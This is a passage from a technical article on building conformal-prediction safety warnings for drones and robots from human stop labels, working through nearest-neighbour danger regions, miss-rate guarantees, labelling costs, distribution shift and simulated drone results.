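If the estimate is 0.96 before a step and 0.24 after it, that step has a factor of 0.25 and is assigned most of the blame. A step that leaves the estimate unchanged has a factor of 1 and is assigned none. In tests where a run became unsafe once its total cost passed a hidden limit of 25, the model assigned most of the blame to the five steps just after the crossing. This is accurate enough to train a policy, but a warning system would need to detect the danger before the crossing.

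Both methods need many labels. RLSF used about 1,950 queries on average in one comparison. On eight simulated tasks, Low and Kumar used between roughly 2,700 and 5,800 labelled runs per task, fewer than RLSF on six of them. In both papers a script gave the labels, so neither measured how tired or inconsistent a person would become. The 100 or 200 flights in the Stanford experiments are not directly comparable, because those experiments started with a working policy or planner, while the other methods had to train one. Still, stopping the robot seems a good way to label for a person who is watching anyway, because it takes one button press, gives more information than a verdict on the whole run, and saves watching the rest. A verdict on the whole run is more attractive when a sensor can supply it automatically. The same choice between labelling moments and labelling runs arises for large robot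 policies.

### Takeovers and reasons

A person who takes over the controls shows the robot a better action, which a stop does not. Korkmaz and Bıyık used this kind of feedback to train a real arm whose initial policy could not complete the block task. After four rounds of three runs each, it reached an 80% success rate. But taking over is harder for the person than stopping the robot. *UniIntervene++* (2026) points out that in most such systems the operator has to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and produce the correction. Many people who can see that a drone will miss a gate could not steer it through.

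A person can also compare runs and give reasons. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) study this with a racing game. They train a neural network on recorded drives to simulate the game. A user drives in this simulator for a few minutes, making some mistakes on purpose, and then compares pairs of short clips. For each pair, the user chooses the better clip and names the most serious reason, which may be hitting another car, driving over a pothole, leaving the road, or just driving more slowly.

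The reason determines how strongly the choice counts. In one setting, a clip scores 1 if the user rejected the other clip as unsafe and 0.75 if the user preferred it for any other reason. A score of 0.5 means no preference. The software fits a reward function to these scores and uses it to plan the car's route. In experiments with real users, including the reasons made driving safer or reduced the kind of accident that the user had ranked as most serious, though the car was sometimes slower or less safe in another way.

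This supplies the reason and some of the information about severity that a stop label lacks, and the user never has to react in real time. But it takes more preparation, since the simulator for the harder version of the game needed 42 hours of training on a computing cluster. As an easier compromise, the labeller could choose a reason from a short menu after each stop. But someone would have to write the menu in advance, and a labeller who objects to a flight through a ladder might not find the right reason on it.

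## How do a few stopped runs become a region of suspected danger?

Feldman and colleagues use very little of what the labeller sees. From each stopped run they keep only the error state, and they treat any new state that lies close to one of these as suspicious. The procedure has four steps:

1. Show the labeller some runs of the policy and keep the N error states from the runs they stop.
2. Choose a way to measure how different two states are.
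3. Score each new state by its distance to the nearest error state.
4. Give a warning when the score is at most a threshold r.

The states that trigger a warning make up the suspected unsafe region, or SUS region in the Stanford paper. A larger r makes the region bigger, so the system misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms.

For a small example, suppose a drone flies down a hall with two pillars in it. To keep the arithmetic simple, let its state be a single number, its sideways position in metres from a line on the floor. A labeller has stopped nine flights, at these positions:

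1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.0, 3.9, 4.3, 4.9, 5.0

The first five flights were heading for one pillar and the other four for the second. A drone at 2.3 has a score of 0.3, because the nearest error state is 2.0. At 3.0 the score is 0.9, because 3.9 is slightly nearer than 2.0.

A real drone's state has more numbers, and the usual measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. With the nine-number state from earlier, this distance mixes units. Unless someone rescales the numbers, a velocity difference of one metre per second counts as much as a position difference of one metre.

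### The idea behind conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the threshold by an argument about ranks. Suppose we have nine old scores and a tenth is about to arrive from the same source. If the ten scores are equally likely to come in any order (statisticians call them exchangeable), the new one is as likely to be the lowest as the second lowest, the third lowest and so on. The chance that it has one of the eight lowest ranks is 8 out of 10, and in that case it is no larger than the eighth smallest of the old scores. With N old scores and no ties,

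P( new score ≤ k-th smallest old score ) = k/(N + 1)

Ties can only raise this probability. To make it at least 1 − ε, where ε is the highest miss rate the user will accept, we take the smallest k that is large enough:

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. For nine scores and ε = 0.2, k is 8.

The extra 1 in N + 1 matters when there are few scores. With nine old scores, a new score has a one in ten chance of exceeding the largest, so the system can't guarantee a miss rate below 10% unless it warns all the time. In general, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee without constant warnings is 1/(N + 1).

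The argument requires exchangeability, which holds when the labelled runs and the future ones are independent draws under the same conditions. It doesn't depend on the shape of the scores' distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that the guarantee holds for any score function, but a badly chosen one can lead to sets so large that the user learns little from them.

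To control the miss rate, the old scores have to come from unsafe examples alone. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) did this in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, for a system that warns drivers and another that predicts failed robot grasps. They point out that 30 dangerous examples are enough for a guaranteed miss rate of 5%, which agrees with the formula, since k is then 30. However, their method starts from an existing safety score, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car. Stop labels come with no such score, so the software has to construct one from the error states and then use error states again to set the threshold.

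### Why the usual version sets data aside

Carelessly using the same examples for both jobs causes problems, because a model usually fits the data it learned from better than new data. The problem is extreme with nearest neighbours. Each old error state is at distance zero from itself, so all nine old scores and the threshold would be zero. The system would then warn only if a drone returned to the exact position of an earlier error.

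The usual remedy is split conformal prediction, which uses one part of the data to construct the score and another part, the calibration set, to choose the threshold. In the hall, we could draw the region around five of the error states and measure how far the other four are from it. Those four weren't used to construct the score, and a future error state won't be either, so the rank argument applies. But four scores can't guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 5, and the region is now built from only five examples.

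Setting aside error states for calibration requires many more runs when failures are rare. If a policy fails once in 100 runs, collecting ten extra error states takes about 1,000 extra runs, and a person has to watch them. In one comparison, Feldman and colleagues used the split version to calibrate some standard classifiers. They set aside ten of their 25 error states for calibration and trained the classifiers on the other 15. With ten calibration states, the lowest miss rate they could guarantee was 1/11, or about 9%. Using all 25 would have lowered it to 1/26, or about 4%.

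It is also hard to know how to divide the data between training and calibration. More training examples make the predictions more accurate, and more calibration examples make the error rate more reliable. Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, derive the best division for several kinds of model that predict a number. Stop labels are often both few and unbalanced, and they note that the fixed ratio most users pick can work badly in either case.

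Full conformal prediction avoids the split. It provisionally adds the new example to the old ones and recomputes every score, so that it treats them all the same way. This often gives more precise predictions than splitting, though not always, according to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). However, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that it requires fitting many more models. For a typical classifier with 25 error states, the software would have to fit 26 models for every state the drone passes through.

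Some models allow shortcuts. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (2025) gives one for models that predict a number by averaging the m nearest examples. If the new example counts as one of its own neighbours, the prediction error is exactly (m − 1)/m times the error from the other m − 1 neighbours, so the software can calculate either error from the other without recomputing the average. Feldman and colleagues found a simpler shortcut for their own score.

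### Theorem V.1 and the nine error states

The shortcut is to measure how far each error state is from its nearest fellow. For error state xᵢ, this distance is

αᵢ = min { d(xⱼ, xᵢ) : j ≠ i }

where d is the chosen measure of difference. Theorem V.1 sets r equal to the k-th smallest of these N distances, with the same k as before. If the old error states and a new one are independent draws from the same distribution, and k is no larger than N, then the new one lies within r of an old one with probability at least 1 − ε.

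In the hall the distances are:

| Error state | Nearest other error state | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| 4.3 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 4.9 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 |

In order of size, the distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. For ε = 0.2 we need the eighth, so r = 0.4. The region is every position within 0.4 metres of an error state. The intervals around the error states overlap near each pillar, so the region covers everything from 0.6 to 2.4 around the first and from 3.5 to 5.4 around the second. A drone at 3.0 gets no warning, but it gets one if it drifts to 2.4.

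This calculation is valid even though each old error state had eight others to be close to and a new one has nine. To prove this, suppose we add the new error state x to the nine old ones and score each of the ten by its distance to the nearest of the other nine. All ten are scored the same way, so the rank argument applies, and the score of x is at most the k-th smallest of the other scores with probability at least 1 − ε. This is full conformal prediction, and so far it still has the drawback that the scores depend on x.

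But x can change an old score in only one way. The nearest neighbour of xᵢ is either the same as before or x itself, so its score is now

min( αᵢ, d(x, xᵢ) ) ≤ αᵢ

Adding x can shorten the old distances but never lengthen them, so without x the k-th smallest distance is the same or larger. Any state that passes the full test therefore also passes the simpler one. The simpler region thus contains the full one and includes at least as many future error states. The software can compute r once, before the drone takes off.

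If we include a drone at 4.6, the distance for error state 4.3 falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the eighth smallest distance also falls to 0.3. The new state's own score is 0.3, so it belongs to the region either way. With an ordinary distance, which is the same in both directions, the regions computed with and without the new state are always identical. The new state can't be closer to any error state than it is to its nearest one, so it can't push an old distance below its own score.

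In two dimensions the intervals become discs, and in more dimensions balls, all with the same radius r. The shared radius is a weakness if one failure is very different from the rest. Suppose the last flight had ended at 7.0 instead of 5.0, which is 2.1 from the nearest other error state. With ε = 0.2 the method ignores that largest distance, and r rises only to 0.6. With ε = 0.1 it has to use the largest distance, so r rises to 2.1 and the region runs from −1.1 to 9.1 without a gap, covering the clear passage between the pillars. With the original endpoint of 5.0, both values of ε gave the same region because the two largest distances were equal.

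### Adding the runs that went well

So far the method has ignored the flights that the labeller let finish, although there are usually more of them. Feldman and colleagues use them by taking a sample of M states from these runs and subtracting the distance to the nearest one:

s(x) = (distance to nearest error state) − (distance to nearest safe state)

A low score still means danger, but a state near an old error state now gets a higher score if a safe run also passed nearby.

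Theorem V.1 is about the nearest error state only, so it isn't obvious that it covers this difference. It does, because the second distance is the same whichever error state we compare x with. We can subtract it from the distance to each error state first and take the minimum afterwards, which gives the same result. The score is then again a minimum over error states, with a new measure of difference:

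d̃(xᵢ, x) = d(xᵢ, x) − (distance from x to nearest safe state)

This measure can be negative, and it can change if we swap the two states. The theorem allows both, because its proof only needs the fact that a minimum can't go up when we add another candidate. We compute the threshold from the error states as before, but first subtract from each αᵢ the distance between xᵢ and its nearest safe state. Because the new measure isn't symmetric, the region can now be slightly larger than the one full conformal prediction would give.

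The shape of the region changes too, at least when d is the squared Euclidean distance. A state x belongs to the part of the region around error state xᵢ if, for every safe state yⱼ,

‖xᵢ − x‖² − ‖yⱼ − x‖² ≤ r

Both squares contain the term ‖x‖², so it cancels and leaves

2(yⱼ − xᵢ) · x ≤ r + ‖yⱼ‖² − ‖xᵢ‖²

Here x appears only once and isn't squared, so the boundary is flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). If r is zero, the boundary lies halfway between the error state and the safe state. A positive r moves it towards the safe state, and a negative r moves it towards the error state. Each error state has one such boundary for each safe state, and together these boundaries cut out a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces. The whole region is the union of N polyhedra, one around each error state. A planner can easily handle flat boundaries as limits on the drone's path.

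In the hall, suppose that safe flights passed at 0.0, 3.0 and 6.0. For the error state at 2.0, the nearest fellow is 0.1 away and the nearest safe state is 1.0 away, so the new value is 0.01 − 1.00 = −0.99. The eighth smallest of the nine values is −0.96, and the region shrinks:

| | Around the first pillar | Around the second pillar | Total width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error states only | 0.6 to 2.4 | 3.5 to 5.4 | 3.7 m |
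| With three safe states | 0.98 to 2.02 | 3.98 to 5.02 | 2.1 m |

Both regions have the same guarantee, but the second leaves more room for safe flights. It excludes the old error state at 3.9, the one closest to a safe flight. The method permits this because it guarantees catching only four out of five future error states.

Unlike a ball, a polyhedron can be unbounded. If the only safe flight had passed at 3.0, the region would include everything below about 2.0 and everything above 4.0, because there would be no safe states farther out to limit it. A drone 20 metres to the side would trigger a warning even though nobody had seen one fail there. This may be sensible caution in an unfamiliar place, but the warning depends on which kind of example is nearest.

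Feldman and colleagues also give a statistical reason for subtracting squared distances. Suppose we knew how densely error states and safe states occur at every point. The best test would then be the ratio of the two densities, since for a given miss rate no other test raises fewer false alarms. We don't know the densities, but we can estimate them by placing a narrow bell curve on each example and adding up the curves. At any point, the nearest example dominates the sum if the curves are narrow enough, and the logarithm of a bell curve falls with the square of the distance. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore roughly

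( (distance to nearest safe state)² − (distance to nearest error state)² ) / 2h

apart from a constant, where h is the variance of the curves. This is the score again, with its sign reversed and on a different scale. With only 25 or 50 error states in many dimensions, such density estimates are crude, so this is a reason to expect the score to work reasonably well and not a proof that it is the best one.

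### A danger score that changes during the run

A warning that is only on or off hides how close the robot is to the threshold. The conformal p-value gives a number instead. Adapted to distances from error states, the definition that Angelopoulos and colleagues use is

p = (1 + number of old distances αᵢ that are at least as large as the new score) / (N + 1)

The value p is the smallest miss rate ε at which the state would fall outside the region, so the system warns whenever p is above the chosen ε. The software can sort the αᵢ once and look up where the new score fits in the list, so it doesn't have to redraw the region for each ε.

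The table follows a drone that drifts from the middle of the hall towards the first pillar. It uses the region without safe states.

| Position | Distance to nearest error state | Old distances at least as large | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 0.90 | 0 of 9 | 0.1 |
| 2.35 | 0.35 | 2 of 9 | 0.3 |
| 2.25 | 0.25 | 3 of 9 | 0.4 |
| 2.15 | 0.15 | 5 of 9 | 0.6 |
| 2.05 | 0.05 | 9 of 9 | 1.0 |

With ε = 0.2, the warning starts at 2.4, where p jumps from 0.1 to 0.3. A more relaxed operator could set ε to 0.5, and the warning would start at 2.2. With nine error states, p can never fall below 0.1, so a value of 0.1 doesn't mean that one flight in ten will fail from there.

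A p-value of 0.3 means that at most 30% of genuine error states would have a p-value that low or lower. The test starts from the assumption that the current state is an error state like the earlier ones, and the warning stays on until there is enough evidence against this. The p-value is not the probability of a crash, because the calculation doesn't include how often the policy fails. The same p-value, like the same warning, is therefore less alarming for a drone that seldom gets into trouble.

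As a running score, p can still show trouble building up. Feldman and colleagues show one gate flight in which p rises as the drone begins to fly over the gate instead of through it, and a successful flight in which p stays low. An operator could slow the drone at a moderate value of p and stop it at a higher one.

### Distances between images

The drone that flew through the gate worked from camera images, so Feldman and colleagues stored images instead of positions and velocities for its warning system. Each image was 50 by 50 pixels in three colours, or 7,500 numbers. Comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor way to judge danger. A slight turn of the camera changes most pixels near the edges of objects without making the drone less safe, while a small shift of the gate in the image may be the only sign that the drone will miss it.

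They therefore converted each image into a latent state, a shorter list of numbers (400 in their case) that a learned model computes from the image, and measured distances between these latent states. They tried four ways to compute them. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a collection of images varies most and records where each image lies along them. Kernel PCA is a variant that can follow curved patterns. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. CLIP is a large network already trained on pictures and their captions.

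If φ is the conversion, the score uses d(φ(xᵢ), φ(x)) in place of d(xᵢ, x). The theorem still applies because it accepts any measure of difference, provided φ is not fitted to the error states used to set the threshold. Fitting φ to those images might place them unusually close together. The distances between them would then be too short compared with those for new error states, and the system would miss more failures than the guarantee allows. Feldman and colleagues met this condition by fitting φ to images from the safe runs, which are more plentiful. CLIP also meets it because it stays fixed.

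A conversion that preserves how an image looks may still lose information that matters for safety. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated aircraft whose exact characteristics the pilot doesn't know. The pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second, and the run fails if the sideways acceleration reaches half the acceleration of gravity. A computer can check this limit, so the experiment needed no human labeller. The aim was to warn the pilot a quarter of a second before the failure, so the researchers stored the readings from that earlier moment as the error state. It combined three successive readings of six numbers each, which also shows how the motion is changing.

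The researchers compared distances between the raw 18 numbers, distances between the six numbers PCA reduced them to, and distances between forecasts. A simple linear model made the forecasts, predicting the six readings a quarter of a second ahead. The forecasts gave fewer false alarms than either alternative. PCA did poorly, probably because it keeps what helps reconstruct the present readings, not what helps predict the next ones. In an unsafe example, p peaked at about the moment the pilot needed the warning.

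Feldman, Harp and colleagues also tried a score based only on the forecast sideways acceleration, without nearest neighbours. It was the only alternative that their method did not beat. Failure in this experiment was defined by sideways acceleration, so such a score is available only when someone can write the safety limit down.

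## What does the guarantee promise, and how many runs must a person watch?

Theorem V.1 is about a single state, but an operator cares about whole runs. Feldman and colleagues therefore extend it in Theorem VI.1. Among future runs of the same policy that the labeller would stop, at most a share ε will pass without a warning, on average over repeated data collection:

P( no warning during the run | the labeller would stop the run ) ≤ ε

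The probability is taken over both the labelled runs and the new run. If many teams each collected their own labels, built a warning system and flew the drone until the labeller would stop it, on average at most a share ε of the teams would get no warning.

### From one state to a whole run

The system checks every state the drone passes through, and successive states are closely related because a drone can't move far in one step. The rank argument doesn't apply to such a sequence, so the theorem about single states doesn't obviously imply anything about runs.

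The proof avoids this problem by using only the last state of a run. A run is unsafe exactly when the labeller stops it, so every unsafe run ends in an error state. Each old error state comes from a different run, so the new one is another independent draw from the same distribution. If the system gives no warning during the whole run, it also gives none at the last state, and the chance of no warning at that state is at most ε.

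The other checks can only lower the miss rate, since a warning at any earlier state also counts. But they increase false alarms, because a safe run of 200 steps gives the system 200 chances to raise one.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem doesn't limit false alarms. It covers only error states, so it would hold even for a system that warned all the time. Luo and colleagues prove that if a system judges a new score only by its rank among T unsafe examples, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (T + 1)ε, where ε is the requested miss rate. With 25 examples and a requested miss rate of 1%, the false alarm rate is at least 74%. More examples help up to a point, but no threshold can separate safe and unsafe runs that pass through similar states.

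The warning may also come too late. The proof counts a warning at the last state as a success, so there may be no time between the warning and the moment the labeller would have stopped the run. Stopping early builds in some margin. In their flight-testing study, Feldman, Harp and colleagues counted a warning only if it came at least a quarter of a second before the failure, and the theorem applied to this stricter definition of a miss. They built the system from ten different data sets and tested it on 500 runs, and the measured miss rate stayed below ε. An engineer could do the same with stop labels by going back a fixed number of steps from each stop. A longer margin probably means more false alarms, because the earlier states look more like ordinary flight.

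The guarantee doesn't cover harms that the labeller doesn't notice, because the labeller's stops define what counts as unsafe. Suppose the drone's downdraught keeps blowing papers off a desk, but the simulator doesn't show it. The labeller lets these flights finish, and the system can fail to warn about all of them without exceeding ε. If the score also uses safe states, states near the desk count as evidence of safety, which makes warnings there less likely.

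### An average over data sets

A company that builds one warning system has only one data set, so the system's miss rate may be higher or lower than the average. This variation is easiest to calculate for split conformal prediction, which sets some error states aside for calibration. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives the exact distribution of the miss rate when there are no ties.

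Suppose 25 error states are available for calibration and the user asks for ε = 0.05, which sets the threshold at the largest of the 25 scores. The true miss rate is above 10% only if all 25 scores fall among the lowest 90% of possible scores, which has a probability of 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. Similarly, the miss rate is above the requested 5% in 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, of data sets. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) argue that this variation between data sets makes the average guarantee much less useful when data are scarce, and they propose a guarantee for the individual system instead.

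For 95% confidence that this particular system's miss rate is at most 5%, the split version needs 59 calibration failures, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The average guarantee needs only 19. Luo and colleagues use a general inequality that would require about 600. Because it allows for miss rates near one half, it requires more failures than necessary when misses are rare.

This calculation doesn't apply to the Stanford method, which doesn't set data aside. The method is a form of full conformal prediction, and Bian and Barber (2022) prove in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* that no guarantee for an individual data set is possible for such methods without further assumptions. They construct a prediction algorithm that, given enough data, is almost always wrong for about a fraction ε of data sets and almost always right for the rest. If a warning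 system behaved this way with ε = 0.05, about one team in twenty would get a system that missed nearly every failure, even though the average miss rate across teams was still 5%.

Bian and Barber designed their algorithm to behave badly, so their result doesn't show that nearest-neighbour warnings also behave badly. Feldman and colleagues tested their method by rebuilding the region 1,000 times from fresh artificial data, with 30 error states and ε = 0.1. The share of new error states inside the region generally stayed near 90%, and it moved closer to 90% with 60 and 120 error states. The title of the 2023 paper *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* states its main result, which requires that adding or removing one example hardly changes the outcome. This seems plausible for the Stanford method with many error states and a moderate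 ε, but doubtful at the smallest possible ε, where a single unusual failure can determine the threshold, as in the hall example.

This matters more to the owner of a fleet than to the owner of one drone, because if a shared warning system turns out worse than expected by chance, every drone that uses it is affected. Luo and colleagues raise a related concern about driver warnings. Few drivers face more than one collision, so it matters little to them whether misses tend to occur together, but a company with many vehicles could have several misses at once. Luo and colleagues found no strong correlation between misses in two driving datasets.

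### How many failures, and how many runs?

With N error states, ε can't go below 1/(N + 1). The experiments with the obstacle-avoiding drone used 25 error states, so the minimum is 1/26, or about 3.8%, and the guaranteed rate changes only in steps of that size. Asking for 4%, 5% or 7% gives the same region, because the threshold is the largest distance in each case.

A small N can also make the region larger than it needs to be. For an ordinary distance without ties, Feldman and colleagues prove that the average coverage (the share of future error states inside the region) exceeds its target by at most 2/(N + 1). With N = 25 this is 2/26, so a target of 80% gives average coverage between 80% and 87.7%. The extra coverage reduces misses but usually adds some false alarms. Part of the excess comes from rounding up, and part from pairs of error states that are each other's nearest neighbours.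 The states in such a pair have the same distance, so the threshold can't separate them. When the score also uses safe states, the limit is 1/(N + 1) + 1/N, which is nearly the same.

How many runs the labeller must watch depends on β, the share of runs that fail. Collecting N failures takes about N/β runs. If each run lasts 25 seconds and the labeller watches all of it, 25 failures require:

| Share of runs that fail | Runs to watch | Viewing time |
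|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 21 minutes |
| 22.5%, as in the gate flights | 111 | 46 minutes |
| 10% | 250 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 1% | 2,500 | 17 hours |

These are averages, and in the last row the 25th failure could easily come after 2,000 runs or after 3,000. Twenty-one minutes of watching is very little work for a warning system. Seventeen hours is still possible, but a person who sees one failure every 40 minutes will probably start to miss some.

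Simulation makes the failures harmless, and the labeller can replay the flights at higher speed, but somebody still has to watch them. Nobody has to watch if a program can give the labels, as in the flight-testing study, where the researchers simulated flights until they had 50 failures. Feldman, Harp and colleagues note that the program could also use a check that is too slow to run in flight, such as an analysis of the loads on the structure. A program can't replace the person when the robot has to learn that person's judgement. It could discard flights that are obviously fine, but the guarantee would then not cover any failure that the program wrongly discarded.

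Recordings of past operation are another source of unsafe examples. Luo and colleagues calibrated their driver warnings on recorded traffic, and most of their experiments used only about 50 unsafe examples. A company that has logged 10,000 runs and knows where its operators pressed the stop button already has its labels. Unlike simulations, recordings capture real conditions, but the policy may have changed since they were made. The calibration set should include only one example from each incident, because frames from the same near miss are not independent.

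### Choosing ε

A user is likely to care more about how often the robot fails without warning than about the miss rate. Theorem VI.1 has a corollary for this. A share β of runs are unsafe, and the system misses at most a share ε of those, so at most εβ of all runs become unsafe without a warning. If the user will tolerate a share η, it follows that

ε ≤ η/β

In the ladder experiment, the labeller stopped 52 of 100 flights and the researchers wanted η = 0.05, which gave ε = 0.05/0.52, or 0.096. The failure rate β is an estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be 62%, in which case the limit on unwarned failures would be 6% instead of 5%. Feldman and colleagues suggest using a cautious upper estimate of β where this difference matters.

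This rule also determines the number of runs. The smallest usable ε is 1/(N + 1), so the user needs at least β/η − 1 failures. Dividing by β gives the number of runs:

runs ≥ 1/η − 1/β

The table shows the result for η = 1%.

| Share of runs that fail | Largest ε allowed | Failures needed | Runs to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 49 | 98 |
| 10% | 10% | 9 | 90 |
| 5% | 20% | 4 | 80 |

The number of runs is always a little below 1/η and hardly depends on how good the policy is. A better policy produces fewer failures to learn from, but its warning system can miss a larger share of them. Some users need fewer than the 2,500 runs calculated earlier for a drone that fails once in 100 flights. If they can tolerate one unwarned failure in 1,000 flights, ε can be 10%, and nine failures from about 900 runs are enough. These are minimums. To also keep false alarms low, Luo and colleagues recommend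 about 1.5/ε − 1 failures instead of 1/ε − 1, which raises the number of runs by at least half.

Very strict targets require more runs than a person can watch. A tolerated rate of one in a million, for example, would require close to a million runs. The formula for the factory arm's safe distance doesn't have this limit, if its assumptions about speeds and braking are right.

### When conditions change after labelling

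All these figures assume that future error states come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, for example if the drone gets a heavier battery or starts from a different side of the room. Only a change in the error states matters, so the guarantee still covers a drone that starts farther from an obstacle but hits it in the same way.

Feldman and colleagues measure the change by the total variation distance d. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any set of states. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Their Theorem VIII.1 is

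P( new error state lies in the region ) ≥ 1 − ε − (N/(N + 1)) (2d − d²)

The paper prints this with ≤, but its proof establishes ≥, which matches the result it relies on from *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*. That result compares the data before and after the new state swaps places with an old one. If the swap does not change the data's distribution, the rank argument still holds. The swap affects two independent states, so the difference it makes is at most 2d − d², which equals 1 − (1 − d)².

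Feldman and colleagues tested the theorem by returning to the drone whose planner ignored the obstacles in the room. The drone tended to hit the upper pillars when it started in the upper half of the room and the lower pillars when it started in the lower half, so they could change the mix of failures by changing where the flights began. They built warning systems with 25 error states and ε = 0.05, and tested each under five different mixes.

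Suppose that 25% of the labelled failures involve the upper pillars and 75% the lower ones, and that the drone later meets both equally often. For a change like this, d is at most half the sum of the changes in the shares, or (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25. The theorem then allows a miss rate of up to

0.05 + (25/26)(0.5 − 0.0625) ≈ 0.47

The measured rate stayed near 5%, as it did under the other mixes when the labelled failures included both kinds of collision.

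The theorem's figure is so pessimistic here partly because it has to hold for every shift of that size. A simpler argument gives a lower figure. Only the new state has changed, not the labelled data, so the miss rate can rise by at most d, to 0.05 + 0.25, or 30%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) discusses this type of limit.

A lemma by Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, gives a still lower limit. If the system misses at most 5% of all failures, and a quarter of them involve the upper pillars, it can miss at most 0.05/0.25, or 20%, of those. A higher rate would push the total above 5% even if the system caught everything else. If upper and lower collisions become equally common, the worst case is that the system misses 20% of the upper ones and none of the lower ones, or 10% overall.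 This assumes that each kind of collision still looks the same and only the frequencies have changed.

The lemma also shows that the guarantee has a weakness even without any shift. The system can miss every failure of a kind that makes up less than 5% of the labelled failures and still keep its overall miss rate within 5%. If the drone hits a glass door in 2% of its failures, the system can miss all of those collisions, however serious, and still meet the guarantee.

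If the labels omit a kind of failure, the theorem gives no useful limit on the miss rate. When Feldman and colleagues labelled only flights from the lower half of the room, the miss rate rose sharply as more test flights began in the upper half, and it came fairly close to the theorem's limit. The system had no error state near the upper pillars, so it had little basis for warning there.

Users can reduce some of these risks by leaving numbers they expect to change out of the comparison. For example, a region based on position alone is unaffected by a change in the drone's usual speed, though it may raise more false alarms because it can't tell a slow approach from a fast one. Users can also keep labelling a few runs after the robot goes into service and check the p-values of the new error states. Without a shift, those values are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, so a series of low values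 suggests failures unlike those in the data.

If the change is known, statisticians can give more weight to the examples that have become more common. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) calls this the standard tool when the inputs shift in a known way. It could help when engineers deliberately start simulated flights in difficult places to collect failures faster. Suppose half of the 25 labelled failures involve the upper pillars, but only a quarter do in real use. The upper failures then get a weight of 0.5 and the lower ones 1.5, and by the usual formula the 25 weighted examples are worth about 20 unweighted ones. Feldman and colleagues leave such weighting for future work. Weighting can't help with a kind of failure that nobody has labelled, so engineers would need new runs under the new conditions.

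## How well did the method work on drones?

The results of the first drone test were easy to check because it needed no human judgement. Feldman and colleagues simulated a room with four pillars and gave the drone's planner no information about them. The drone started each run at a random point in a ring outside the pillars and had to reach the middle of the room and hover there. The simulator ended a run when the drone hit a pillar, so a collision took the place of a person's stop. The drone hit a pillar in 52% of the runs, so it would take about 48 runs to collect the 25 collisions the researchers used to build the warning system.

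They then simulated 50 new runs with ε = 0.2 and ended each one at the first warning. No drone hit a pillar. The guarantee allows collisions without a warning in up to 0.2 × 52%, or 10.4%, of runs, which is about five in 50. The result was better partly because earlier states can trigger the warning too. But 50 runs can't show that the collision rate is zero. If the true rate were 6%, about one such test in twenty would still have no collisions. In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, Feldman and colleagues reported collisions in 4% of the 50 runs, with the same ε and number of labelled collisions.

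Ending the run at the warning makes the task easier than for a real drone, which has to brake. A drone flying at two metres per second and braking at four metres per second squared needs another half metre to stop. The labels also marked the moment of collision, so they didn't include the margin that an early stop would provide. The test therefore shows that the warnings came before the collisions, but not that they left enough time to prevent them.

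In a larger test, Feldman and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with 20 new data sets of 25 collisions each and checked every resulting system on 500 runs. For values of ε between 1/26 and 25/26, the share of runs that ended in a collision without a warning stayed within the guarantee. They also compared three scores on the same data: the distance to the nearest error state, the distance to the nearest safe state, and the difference between the two. All three kept misses within the limit, but the difference consistently gave the fewest false alarms. The score based on safe states alone did poorly because a new flight could start far from every recorded safe flight without being in danger.

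### Comparison with standard classifiers

For comparison, the researchers tried three ordinary machine-learning classifiers on the same collisions: a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees; a support vector machine, which fits a boundary that separates safe states from error states by a wide margin; and a small neural network. They also trained a balanced version of each, which gives safe and error states equal total weight in training. Without balancing, a classifier that labels every state safe is right nearly all the time, because the data contain far more safe states than error states.

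The balanced random forest did about as well as the nearest-neighbour method, while the other five classifiers raised more false alarms at the same miss rate. The classifiers had fewer error states to learn from because they needed a separate calibration set. Anyone who wanted a guaranteed miss rate from them would face the same problem, so the comparison is fair as a test of complete systems, but it is weaker evidence of which classifier is best at recognising danger. Feldman and colleagues don't expect nearest neighbours always to do best, and someone with data from several hundred failures would have less reason to avoid the alternatives.

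The method does have a practical advantage over the forest, because a planner can treat the flat-faced shapes that make up the method's danger region as obstacles. The forest's danger region is much harder to turn into limits on a flight path. Its output at any point is an average over 500 trees, each of which could divide the nine-dimensional state space into as many as 256 boxes.

### Warnings from camera images

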